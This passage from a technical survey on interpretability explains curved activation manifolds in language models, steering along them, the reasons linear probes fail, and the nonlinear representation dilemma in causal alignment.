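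They also looked for positions between the days. In layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. They didn't compare these shifts with the effect of unrelated phrases. When Gupta and colleagues made that comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, phrases about the weather moved the days about as far.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break

The line-breaking study *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) goes further by tracing a curve through the steps of a computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word won't fit. In the study's main example, lines hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten with its space and full stop. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it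 has to work out the lengths itself.

The model's first two layers compute the number of characters so far in the current line. Five attention heads in the first layer roughly estimate this count from the number of tokens since the last newline, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight ray, but the sum of the outputs follows a curve. The five heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

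To find the shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after these layers for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. Ten directions from a sparse dictionary cover the same curve. Each is active over a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows. The activations at newline tokens encode the width of the line that just ended, along a similar curve.

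The model then has to compare the count with the width. An attention head does this by multiplying the current activation by a query matrix and earlier activations by a key matrix. It attends most to the earlier tokens whose keys have the largest inner product with the query. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices rotate the count curve relative to the width curve, so that a count of $i$ lines up with a width slightly larger than $i$. Such a head attends to the previous newline just before the line is full, whatever the width. A random head in the same layer did not align the curves this way.

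One of these heads alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left. The model combines several heads, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that separates all the different numbers of characters left.

The last step, determining whether the next word fits on the line, is linear. About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions. If $r$ characters remain and the word needs $\ell$, it fits when $r - \ell \geq 0$, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted newlines with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the error arises because Gurnee and colleagues used the true next word instead of the model's prediction.

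Researchers tested whether the model uses its character count by intervening on the activations that represent it. Ablating the count's subspace in an early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, they also subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. They made this swap in three early layers at the last two tokens, keeping the tokens' counts six characters apart. Changing only the six dimensions that contain the curve was enough to change the newline prediction. A similar swap worked later in the model for the number of characters left in the line.

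Another test changed the text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads also respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the example, these heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the newline prediction failed. Of 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mainly code symbols. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the newline tended to reduce the newline's probability more.

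### What a probe for the count would miss

A linear probe predicts the character count after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A researcher could easily conclude that the model stores the count as a single number along one direction, but the boundary heads couldn't do their job with such a representation. If the query for count $i$ is $ai + b$ and the key for width $k$ is $ck + d$, their product is

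$$(ai + b)(ck + d)$$

For a given width, this is a straight line in $i$. It is largest at one end of the range of counts, so the head can't pick out the counts just below $k$. On a circle, where each character turns the activation by an angle $\omega$, a rotation by $\omega\varepsilon$ gives

$$q_i^\top k_k = \cos\big(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

This is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The same rotation works for every width, because only the difference $k - i$ matters.

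The extra bends make the comparison sharper because the inner product falls faster away from its peak. If the counts go around a circle once every 150 characters, the inner product ten characters from the peak is only 9% lower than at the peak. With second and third harmonics of the same radius added, it is 37% lower. Gurnee and colleagues give another reason for using several dimensions, which is that fitting 150 distinguishable steps along one direction would make the activations for long lines very large.

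This kind of comparison only works for curves that a linear map can slide along themselves, such as a circle or a set of harmonics. Gurnee and colleagues checked how close the count curve comes to a set of harmonics and found that the harmonics explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

A probe for the count also doesn't detect the width, which the model represents at the newline tokens, or the rotation, which is in the attention heads' weights. Ablating only the probe's direction would leave much of the curve in place, so a weak effect could wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use the count. Gurnee and colleagues began with one-dimensional probes and patching and made little progress. They didn't yet know to separate the count from the width, or that the width would appear only at newlines.

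The interventions are strong evidence that position along the curve controls the newline. But every swap inserted the average activation for a real count, so all the inserted points lay on the curve. The swaps could have had the same effect if the 150 counts had been unrelated points that the model looked up one by one. The evidence that the bend matters comes from the weights and from the argument that one dimension wouldn't be enough. The fixed offset between the two rotated curves makes a lookup table implausible.

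### The count curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looks for the same curve in models with public weights. It uses 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters, linear probes at every layer, and principal component analysis of the average activation at each count.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in first three components |
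|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Most of these models have a smooth curve with the counts in order, so the shape is not unique to Claude. GPT-2's curve is much less regular, and the GPT-2 models predicted at most 19.7% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech attributes the gap more to training data than to size.

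Other results differ from the original study. The probes have a lower $R^2$, and none peaks in the first two layers. Three components explain about as much of the variance as six did in Claude. But a lower $R^2$ doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents the count less accurately. If the counts went once around a plain circle, a linear probe could reach an $R^2$ of only about 0.61, even with no noise in the representation. The probe on Gemma-3-4B reaches only 0.49, yet the Gemma-3 models predicted between 64% and 75% of line breaks.

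T-Tech also measures how the curve turns in the plane of the first two components. In the strongest models, the fit gives one turn about every 155 characters, close to the line width. This is limited evidence for a clock-like code, because principal component analysis also bends sequences that have no circle in them. For a random walk of 150 steps, it would produce an arch with a fitted period of about 184 characters, close to GPT-2's 177. Repeating the analysis with 80-character lines would help distinguish the two, since a fixed code would keep its period, while an arch's period would shrink with the range of counts.

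The reproduction includes no interventions and no search for the rotating heads. It is evidence that the curve exists in other models, but it doesn't test whether those models compare it with the line width in the same way.

### Steering along a curve and across it

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two routes between values directly. On a plain circle of weekdays, Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or 154°. The midpoint of the straight line between them lies at a distance from the centre of

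$$\cos\left(\frac{3\pi}{7}\right) \approx 0.22$$

times the radius. Steering halfway in a straight line therefore puts the activation at 22% of the circle's radius, far from the activations for any day. The route along the circle stays at full radius and passes Tuesday and Wednesday.

Their activation manifolds are the splines they fitted at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each task, they also fitted a behaviour manifold, a similar curve through the model's average output probabilities for each correct answer. They took the square root of each probability so that the straight-line distance between outputs corresponds to the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between probability distributions.

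Before intervening, they checked whether distances in the two spaces agree. The table shows how distances along the behaviour manifold correlate with distances along the activation manifold, then with straight-line distances between activations. The other columns give the results of steering in each direction.

| Task | Distance correlation: curve / straight | Departure from ordinary outputs: curve / straight | Fit of recovered path to the curve, $R^2$: recovered / straight |
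|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are less informative than they look, because length along a curve adds up from one value to the next. If every step from one age to the next had the same length within each space, the correlation would be exactly 1, even if the activations for all the ages were at right angles to each other. Straight-line distances would then be equal for every pair and contain no information about the order. So the correlation can be high along the curve and low in a straight line even if the ages don't form a smooth curve. For weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues at least took the order from the angle in the first two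 principal components, not from the labels.

For the first steering experiment, they moved the activation from one value's centroid to another's in 50 steps. Along the curve, the probability passed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. In a straight line, it tended to jump between values that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint, words outside the task sometimes became likelier than any single value. To measure how far an output $p$ departs from ordinary outputs, they used its distance from the nearest point $q$ on the behaviour manifold:

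$$d(p) = \min_q\Big(-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}\Big)$$

The sum of this over each path was on average 2.8 times as large for straight steering as for steering along the curve. But straight steering also replaced the entire activation at every step, while steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of the difference may come from the information that straight steering erased.

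In the reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the behaviour manifold and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce the outputs along it. The search began on the straight line between two centroids and moved towards the curved activation manifold in all four tasks. This is better evidence than the correlations, because the search used no information about that manifold and was not required to follow it.

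The search for a path was still constrained. For months, letters and ages, it included a small penalty on unusually long activations. The stated reason was that such activations offered a shortcut, which suggests that very different activations can produce similar outputs. The $R^2$ also covers only the directions in which the fitted curve extends, so it ignores any deviation in other directions.

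The method also works on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model the sequence of nouns visited on a long random walk across it. The model's activations for the nouns formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet mostly changed the row of the model's predictions, and steering along the other mostly changed the column. The arrangement of the nouns was new to the model, so word statistics from training can't explain the sheet.

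In the simulated car's network, distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight lines. But the "behaviour" in this comparison was a set of probabilities computed from the distances between activations and centroids, so some agreement was guaranteed. The predicted pictures, which blur when the activation leaves the curve, are more convincing evidence that the network uses the curve.

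### Curved steering in other settings

*The Shape of Beliefs* gives Llama 3.2 1B a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly match the distribution. The direction of a probe trained for a particular mean turns gradually as that mean changes, and the probe for a mean of 350 can be interpolated from those for 300 and 400. A fixed direction for "higher mean" is therefore accurate only over a small range of means.

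The steering experiment started with activations for a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and moved them towards those for a mean of 700. Halfway along the straight line, the predicted mean was 500, but the distribution had become much wider. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. A second method, which followed the probe directions as they turned, also preserved the width, but only for means between 300 and 500.

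These interventions took place at the last layer, where only a rescaling of the activation and a linear readout remain. If the readout were exactly linear and the outputs exactly normal, the straight line would have worked perfectly, because averaging the two log-probabilities gives

$$\tfrac12\log \mathcal{N}(x;300,100) + \tfrac12\log \mathcal{N}(x;700,100) = \log \mathcal{N}(x;500,100) - 2$$

and the constant disappears when the model normalises its probabilities. The widening must therefore come from the rescaling or from outputs that aren't exactly normal. It can't be a failure of later layers to compute with the curve, because there are no later layers.

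The model also produces wide distributions without any intervention. When the mean of the numbers in the prompt switched from 300 to 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So a wide output may be an ordinary response to conflicting evidence. Whether steering has left the range of ordinary activations depends on which inputs we use to define that range.

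*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies curved steering to traits such as power-seeking and humour. The method maps each activation into a space that includes products of its coordinates, takes a straight step there from one class average towards the other, and maps the result back, so the step is curved in the original space. On artificial data from patches of a sphere, the method came at least as close to the target class as straight steering in 72.9% of settings, and its advantage was clearest when the sphere was strongly curved.

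In 16 comparisons on two small language models, curved steering did better than straight steering in ten, did worse in five and tied in one. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that curved steering "consistently outperforms" straight steering. In Llama 3.2 1B, curved steering increased the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. But for rudeness in the same model, straight steering raised the score by 85.7 points out of 100 and curved steering by only 26.1.

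Raval and colleagues also treat the difference between distances along the activation surface and straight-line distances as evidence of curvature. But they measure the straight lines in the compressed space of another network and the curved paths on the scale of the original activations. If distances on the original scale were three times those in the compressed space, even a flat surface would give a ratio of 3 between the two measurements, so the ratio is meaningful only after matching the scales. Their scores measure how strongly a trait appears, and a method can strengthen a trait without following any shape that the model uses.

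### From better steering to use of the shape

Steering along the curve often produces more ordinary outputs. This may be because later layers compute with the shape, or because they work well on activations close to those they normally receive, whatever shape those activations form. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry constrains the model's behaviour, but most of their results fit both explanations.

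Their splines pass exactly through every centroid, so a path from Monday to Thursday visits the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. If each of these produces its own day, the output has to go through the days in order. Seven unrelated points would give the same sequence, because the researchers chose which points the path visits and in what order. A useful control would join neighbouring centroids with straight segments, which on a plain circle stay at least 90% of the radius from the centre. If the segments work as well as the spline, the benefit comes from passing through the centroids, not from the curve between them.

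A simple readout can also make straight steering look worse, even though it does no computation on the circle. Suppose the score for each day is ten times the activation's coordinate in that day's direction, on a circle of radius 1, and the model turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. At Monday's position, Monday gets 96% and each neighbour gets 2%. Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle, those two days get 50% each. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday lies in the same direction but at 22% of the radius. The scores there are smaller, and this alone spreads out the probabilities, giving Tuesday and Wednesday 40% each and Monday and Thursday 9% each.

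The same readout produces something close to a jump on the straight path. Tuesday is the most likely answer for only 14% of that path, compared with 33% of the path around the circle. In an experiment with a few noisy prompts, the model could easily appear to skip Tuesday because that stretch is so short.

The choice of layer further weakens the inference. By layer 28 of 32, at the last token, the model has probably worked out most of the answer, so steering there changes the result of the arithmetic rather than one of its inputs. Wurgaft and colleagues leave intermediate variables to future work. Steering at earlier layers, where Modell's steering of release dates had its effect, would test more of the computation.

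We can separate the explanations by testing activations for which they predict different outputs. In the line-breaking model, three boundary heads would read only three numbers from the six-dimensional count subspace when a passage has a single line width. Many points far from the curve should therefore give these heads the same three numbers as a count that is ten characters higher. If those numbers determine where the model puts the newline, moving the activation to such a point should bring the newline ten characters earlier. An equally large move that leaves the three numbers unchanged should have no effect. If the model only needs activations close to ordinary ones, both moves should disrupt its predictions by similar amounts, with no consistent shift of ten characters. The experiment would have to include any other heads that read the count.

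In the closest existing result, Mistral still gave the answer predicted by a point's angle when the point was far from the weekday circle. This is evidence against the idea that the model can only handle activations close to those it normally produces. But it better supports the idea that the model uses a plane and an angle than the idea that it uses a circle.

We could also rotate the boundary heads' query matrices and leave the heads' inputs unchanged. Rotating them by the angle that corresponds to ten characters should move the newline by ten characters at every line width, including widths we didn't use to choose the rotation. Because the count activations would stay the same, unusual inputs to the heads couldn't explain the result. As a control, we could rotate the matrices by the same angle in a different plane. If only the rotation along the curve shifted the newline by the predicted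 amount, we would have direct evidence that the model computes with the curve's shape.

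## What to conclude when a linear probe fails

A linear probe can fail for several reasons, and only one of them is that the model doesn't represent the concept. It makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to test.

| Possible reason | How to test it | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Refit the probe on growing shares of the data | The held-out score is still rising |
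| Wrong layer or token | Probe every layer and several positions | The probe works elsewhere |
| Labels unlike the model's own variable | Relabel the data, or fit separate probes to parts of it | A linear probe reads the new labels |
| Curved code | Fit several linear outputs | Some functions of the value are readable |
| Code that no linear probe reads | Intervene using an explicit hypothesis about the code | The output changes as predicted where linear swaps fail |
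| No representation | Rule out the others and examine the model's behaviour | The output doesn't depend on the concept |

### Too little data, or the wrong place

Suppose the best linear readout of a concept would explain half of its variance. If the activations have $d$ dimensions and are normally distributed, ordinary regression on $n$ examples has an expected squared error on new inputs of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)$$

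where $\sigma^2$ is the error of the best readout. With 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 examples, the error is twice that of the best readout, so the held-out $R^2$ is 0. With 40,960 examples, it is 0.44. A penalty on large weights softens the problem, but the first result would still be easy to mistake for a missing concept.

When a probe fails, researchers can plant a signal in the activations to measure how large a signal the probe could have detected. They give the examples random labels, then add a small vector to the activations with one label and subtract it from the others. They lengthen the vector until the probe detects it. The probe's failure on the real concept is then evidence against a linear code of that size or larger, at least in directions with a similar amount of noise.

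The search should also include token positions where the model would need the concept. In the line-breaking model, for example, the line width appears at newline tokens, so a probe for line width at ordinary words could fail at every layer.

### Labels that differ from the model's own variable

Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello to predict legal next moves. Li and others tested whether its activations contain the state of the board, labelling each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes failed to recover these labels. Nonlinear probes recovered them, and interventions based on those probes changed the model's predicted moves, so the model seemed to store the board in nonlinear form.

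In 2023, Nanda and others changed the labels to empty, "mine" and "theirs", where "mine" means the piece belongs to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes worked.

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the piece belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ otherwise. Let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The colour of the piece, with black as $+1$, is

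$$c = t\,m$$

If both players are to move equally often, regardless of who owns the piece, then $\mathbb{E}[c\,m] = \mathbb{E}[t] = 0$. A direction that encodes $m$ perfectly is therefore useless to a linear probe for colour. The correct weight on that direction is positive when black is to move and equally negative when white is to move, so the two cancel when the probe is fitted to all positions together.

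When a linear probe fails, researchers can split the data by a variable that may interact with the concept, such as whose turn it is in a board game, and fit a probe to each part. If both probes succeed with roughly opposite weights, the model probably represents the product of the label and the splitting variable.

The earlier interventions couldn't have revealed the mistake. At any given turn, changing a piece from black to white is the same as changing its owner, so both descriptions predict the same legal moves. An intervention can therefore succeed even when the researcher has named the wrong variable.

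### Codes that need several outputs

If the model stores a concept on a curve, such as the weekday circle, a single linear output may fail where several would succeed. Researchers can divide the concept's range into intervals and fit a linear output for each, or use the Manifold Probe to search for functions of the concept's value that a linear probe can read. If they find one, the first probe had a poor target, and they don't need a nonlinear probe yet.

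### A code that no linear probe reads

The clearest example of an encoding that linear probes can't read comes from small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. When a network starts to repeat the sequence, a single vector has to hold all of it. The smallest networks add the symbols together at decreasing scales, like the layers of an onion.

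A version with one number shows why this defeats a linear probe. Let three symbols $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and store them as

$$h = s_1 + 0.4\,s_2 + 0.16\,s_3$$

For the sequence $+,-,-$, $h$ is 0.44, which is positive, so the first symbol is $+$. Subtracting 1 leaves $-0.56$, so the second is $-$. Adding 0.4 leaves $-0.16$, so the third is also $-$. This method works for any scaling factor below 0.5, because each symbol then contributes more to $h$ in magnitude than all the later symbols combined.

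A linear probe on $h$ can only set a threshold. It reads the first symbol perfectly, but its accuracy is at most 75% on the second and 62.5% on the third. The third symbol switches between $+$ and $-$ seven times as $h$ increases, and a ninth would switch 511 times. A nonlinear probe could in principle learn these switches, but this becomes very hard as their number grows.

The networks also use peeling to repeat a sequence. After a network produces a symbol, it receives that symbol as its next input and can remove it from the stored vector. In networks with 64 hidden units, a linear probe for the sequence was 1% accurate, a nonlinear probe was 4% accurate, and a probe that removed one symbol at a time was 97% accurate. The low scores must be for whole sequences, because guessing a single symbol would be right about 3% of the time. A linear probe may therefore still have read the first symbol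 or two.

Csordás and colleagues also intervened on the stored vector. They first searched for a separate linear subspace for each symbol, then for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and swapped these subspaces between sequences. For the onion hypothesis, they replaced the symbol at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference between two learned vectors:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

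In the second formula, every letter on the right-hand side except $j$ is a learned vector with one entry per hidden number, and the operations apply to each entry separately.

| Hidden numbers | Linear probe (%) | Swap by symbol (%) | Swap by pair (%) | Scaled replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 31 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 89 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
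| 512 | 97 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The labels also don't match the model's variable in the network with 256 hidden numbers. A linear probe decodes single symbols well, but swapping them one at a time mostly fails because the network stores pairs of symbols.

The success of scaled replacement (last column) doesn't by itself identify an onion code, because the method also works in the largest networks, which give each symbol its own subspace. In the small networks, the case for an onion code also depends on the failure of linear swaps. In addition, fixing the scaling parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1 reduced accuracy from 87% to 21%.

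It is unclear whether language models use onion codes. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers. They suggest that large models might benefit from such a code because they must fit many concepts into a small residual stream, but point out that it only suits information the network reads in a fixed order. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained language model stores nonlinearly. A failed linear probe on such a model is therefore weak evidence for an onion code, and the earlier explanations deserve more attention.

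### What a more flexible probe costs

The usual response to a failed linear probe is to try a nonlinear one. The trouble is that a nonlinear probe can compute the concept itself. Suppose a model stores two unrelated bits, $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$, along perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1:

$$h = a\,u + b\,v$$

Their exclusive-or tells us whether they differ. As in the toy network that compared two inputs, no linear probe can read this from $h$. But $(u+v)^\top h = a+b$, and

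$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b) = |a+b|$$

is 2 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ. A probe with only two hidden units therefore reports the exclusive-or perfectly, although the model never computed it. If the model stores 100 bits in this way, the same kind of probe can report the exclusive-or of any of the 4,950 pairs. The colour of an Othello piece is another exclusive-or, of ownership and turn.

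A control task with random labels doesn't reveal this problem, because the probe learns a simple rule and memorises nothing.

Pimentel and others argued in 2020 that restricting the probe is misguided if the question is how much information the activations hold. The activation $h$ is computed from the input text $x$, so for any property $Z$,

$$I(Z;h) \leq I(Z;x)$$

The activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does, and they contain exactly as much if different sentences always produce different activations. If the purpose of a probe is to measure this information, researchers should use the best probe they can find, because a weak one underestimates it. But the result would then be uninteresting, because it would be the same for every layer that keeps inputs distinct, including the layers of an untrained network.

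One reply is to measure only the information that a specified family of probes can extract. By that measure, the toy network's layers do differ. If all four cases are equally common, linear probes can extract no information from the inputs about whether they are equal, but can extract all of it from the next layer.

This leaves the choice of probe family. Voita and Titov's code length accounts for the effort of learning the probe, and Pimentel and others later proposed reporting accuracy at many levels of probe complexity instead of choosing one. Another option is to match the probe to the part of the network that would use the activation. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons in a transformer both begin by rescaling the activation and taking weighted sums, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe. But a multilayer perceptron can then compute an exclusive-or, so this argument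 doesn't rule out small nonlinear probes.

A nonlinear probe is most useful for generating hypotheses. If it succeeds where the linear probe failed, researchers can look for the linearly readable variables it combines, as Nanda and others did for Othello. They should also run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model.

### Any network can match any algorithm

Interventions test what the network does with its activations, but they don't necessarily settle the question, because a flexible enough intervention has the same weakness as a flexible probe. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

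The result concerns interchange interventions through an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that re-expresses an activation as a list of new coordinates. Researchers replace some coordinates with those from another input, apply $\phi^{-1}$ to get an activation again, and let the network continue. When $\phi$ is a rotation, this amounts to swapping a linear subspace. The theorem allows any invertible function and makes five assumptions:

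- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different activations to different inputs.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to assign one neuron to each variable of the algorithm in the right order, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds $\phi$ as a lookup table. There are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so $\phi$ can map each ordinary activation to a list of coordinates in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. If we swap one coordinate, it identifies the source input and the others identify the base input, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would output after the swap. This combination of coordinates never arises on an ordinary input, so $\phi^{-1}$ can map it to any unused activation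 that makes the network give that output. The third assumption ensures that there are enough of these activations.

The alignment map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to output the answer it receives. The fifth assumption covers runs without a swap, where $\phi^{-1}$ undoes $\phi$, so the map can't correct the network's mistakes.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used reversible neural networks as the nonlinear maps and tested them on the two-name task in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. On randomly initialised models, which can't do the task, the maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on held-out examples.

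Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, the most complex maps exceeded 80% before training, and simpler ones improved during training.

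This is useful evidence because it suggests that training arranges information in a form that simple maps can use. But it doesn't establish how complex a map we should trust. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the accuracy of these maps follows the model's own, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally. They call the choice a dilemma because linear maps may miss nonlinear codes, while unrestricted maps can find any algorithm in any model.

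Geiger and colleagues connect the choice of maps to older arguments by Putnam and Searle that almost any object implements almost any computation if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. Geiger and colleagues defend the view that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps, and they think generalisation and prediction are the best guides to choosing that class. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that locating each of the algorithm's variables in the network requires explicitly assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables, since agreement under interventions doesn't locate them by itself.

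### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the lookup table, but some false matches remain. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes alignments that join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $h = (g, n)$. The first is the gender of a sentence's subject, $-1$ for "man" and $+1$ for "woman", and the model ignores it when choosing the verb. The second is grammatical number, and the model writes "are" when $n$ is positive and "is" otherwise. Every subject is singular, so $n = -1$. Now consider the invertible linear map

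$$\phi(g,n) = (g,\; n-g)$$

The new coordinates are $(-1, 0)$ for "man" and $(1, -2)$ for "woman". Replacing the first coordinate of "man" with that of "woman" gives $(1, 0)$, which maps back to $g = 1$ and $n = 1$, so the model writes "are". The intervention seems to show that the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, which is absurd.

A rotation is more limited because it can change $n$ here by at most half the difference in gender. That moves $n$ from $-1$ to 0, which doesn't quite reach "are". If the gender coordinates were $\pm 2$, a rotation would succeed. This resembles the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues found, except that the model does use the number direction on ordinary inputs.

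Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions separate the activations and outputs clearly enough. They state this for every pair of inputs, but it fails in the example above when a sentence is paired with itself. Swapping the sentence's coordinates with its own changes nothing, so the network still outputs "is" after "woman", while the false algorithm predicts "are". The guarantee can hold only for swaps between the two groups, or when the network already solves the task.

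Two experiments show that the practical danger remains. In Pythia-1b, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions produced the false link between gender and verb number. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of map seemed to locate the "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. The second case is more serious because the algorithm is plausible and rotations had failed to find the variable.

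Three further tests gave evidence against the carry variable. Ablating the two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random planes left it at 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge that backup mechanisms could hide some of the effect. They then moved activations to points across the plane and recorded the outputs. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia, by contrast, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form. Finally, the researchers could make the same carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten.

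Researchers can easily adapt the last test by trying to align the network with an algorithm it certainly doesn't follow. If this false algorithm fits about as well as the proposed one, the intervention accuracy is not evidence for either.

### Do smoothness, low dimension and new data help?

The dilemma affects many manifold methods less than their name suggests. The Manifold Probe allows flexible functions of the concept's value but reads the activations linearly, so it can't compute an exclusive-or from two stored bits. The dilemma is more serious for methods that first transform the activations nonlinearly, such as curved steering.

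Smoothness helps only if there is a limit on how much the map can stretch. The lookup table in the proof can send neighbouring activations to completely unrelated coordinates, but the reversible networks that fitted random models were continuous. Suppose neither $\phi$ nor its inverse can increase a distance by more than a factor of $L$. A swap then satisfies

$$\lVert h' - h_b \rVert \leq L^2\,\lVert h_s - h_b \rVert$$

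where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations and $h'$ is the result. For a rotation, $L = 1$, so the swap can't move an activation further than the distance between the two inputs. With a large $L$, a tiny difference between inputs can become a large push on the output. Researchers who use nonlinear maps could report an estimate of $L$ with the accuracy.

Low dimension is a weaker safeguard. Swapping one coordinate per variable is enough for the theorem, and the false link between gender and number also used only one. A spline is one-dimensional too, yet it can fit any set of centroids. A low-dimensional fit is therefore weak evidence without a limit on stretching or bending.

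Testing on new data works well against memorisation, but only if the new data differ enough from the training data. The maps for the two-name task succeeded on held-out sentences that used familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. The maps had learned about particular names rather than a variable in the network. The corresponding test for a curve is to fit it without any examples of some values of the concept, then test it on those values.

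Held-out data are less useful against parasite features. A direction that separates "man" from "woman" will probably separate "king" from "queen" too, so the false link should carry over to new subjects. Ablation and deliberately false algorithms are better tests. No combination of these checks has been proven to exclude every false match.

### When the concept may not be there

A claim that a model doesn't represent a concept needs evidence from behaviour as well as from probes. Researchers can compare inputs that differ only in the concept and see whether the output changes. They can reasonably conclude that the model probably doesn't compute the concept on these inputs if the output stays the same, linear probes fail at every relevant position, and the probes would have detected a planted signal of modest size. The activations may still contain enough information for someone else to compute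 the concept.

If the model solves a task that seems to require the concept, it may be using a method that doesn't need it. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but it may do so without a separate carry variable. The rotations may have failed because the model doesn't use the proposed algorithm, in which case the success of the more flexible map obscured a correct result.

Easy concepts can also hide harder ones. *Representation biases* (2025) compares networks trained on both an easy and a hard task with networks trained only on the easy one. Their representations look very similar, although the first group also computes the answer to the hard task. Researchers who find the easy linear features aren't mistaken about them, since those features do affect the networks' behaviour, but they may miss the hard features unless they already know what to look for. The study's analysis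 of one nonlinear feature relied on knowing every pattern in which a network could represent it, which is rarely possible for a language model.

This can happen when the hard feature accounts for little of the variance, even if later layers depend on it as much as on the easy one. A linear probe could still find the hard feature if there were little noise in its direction and someone had thought to label the data for it.
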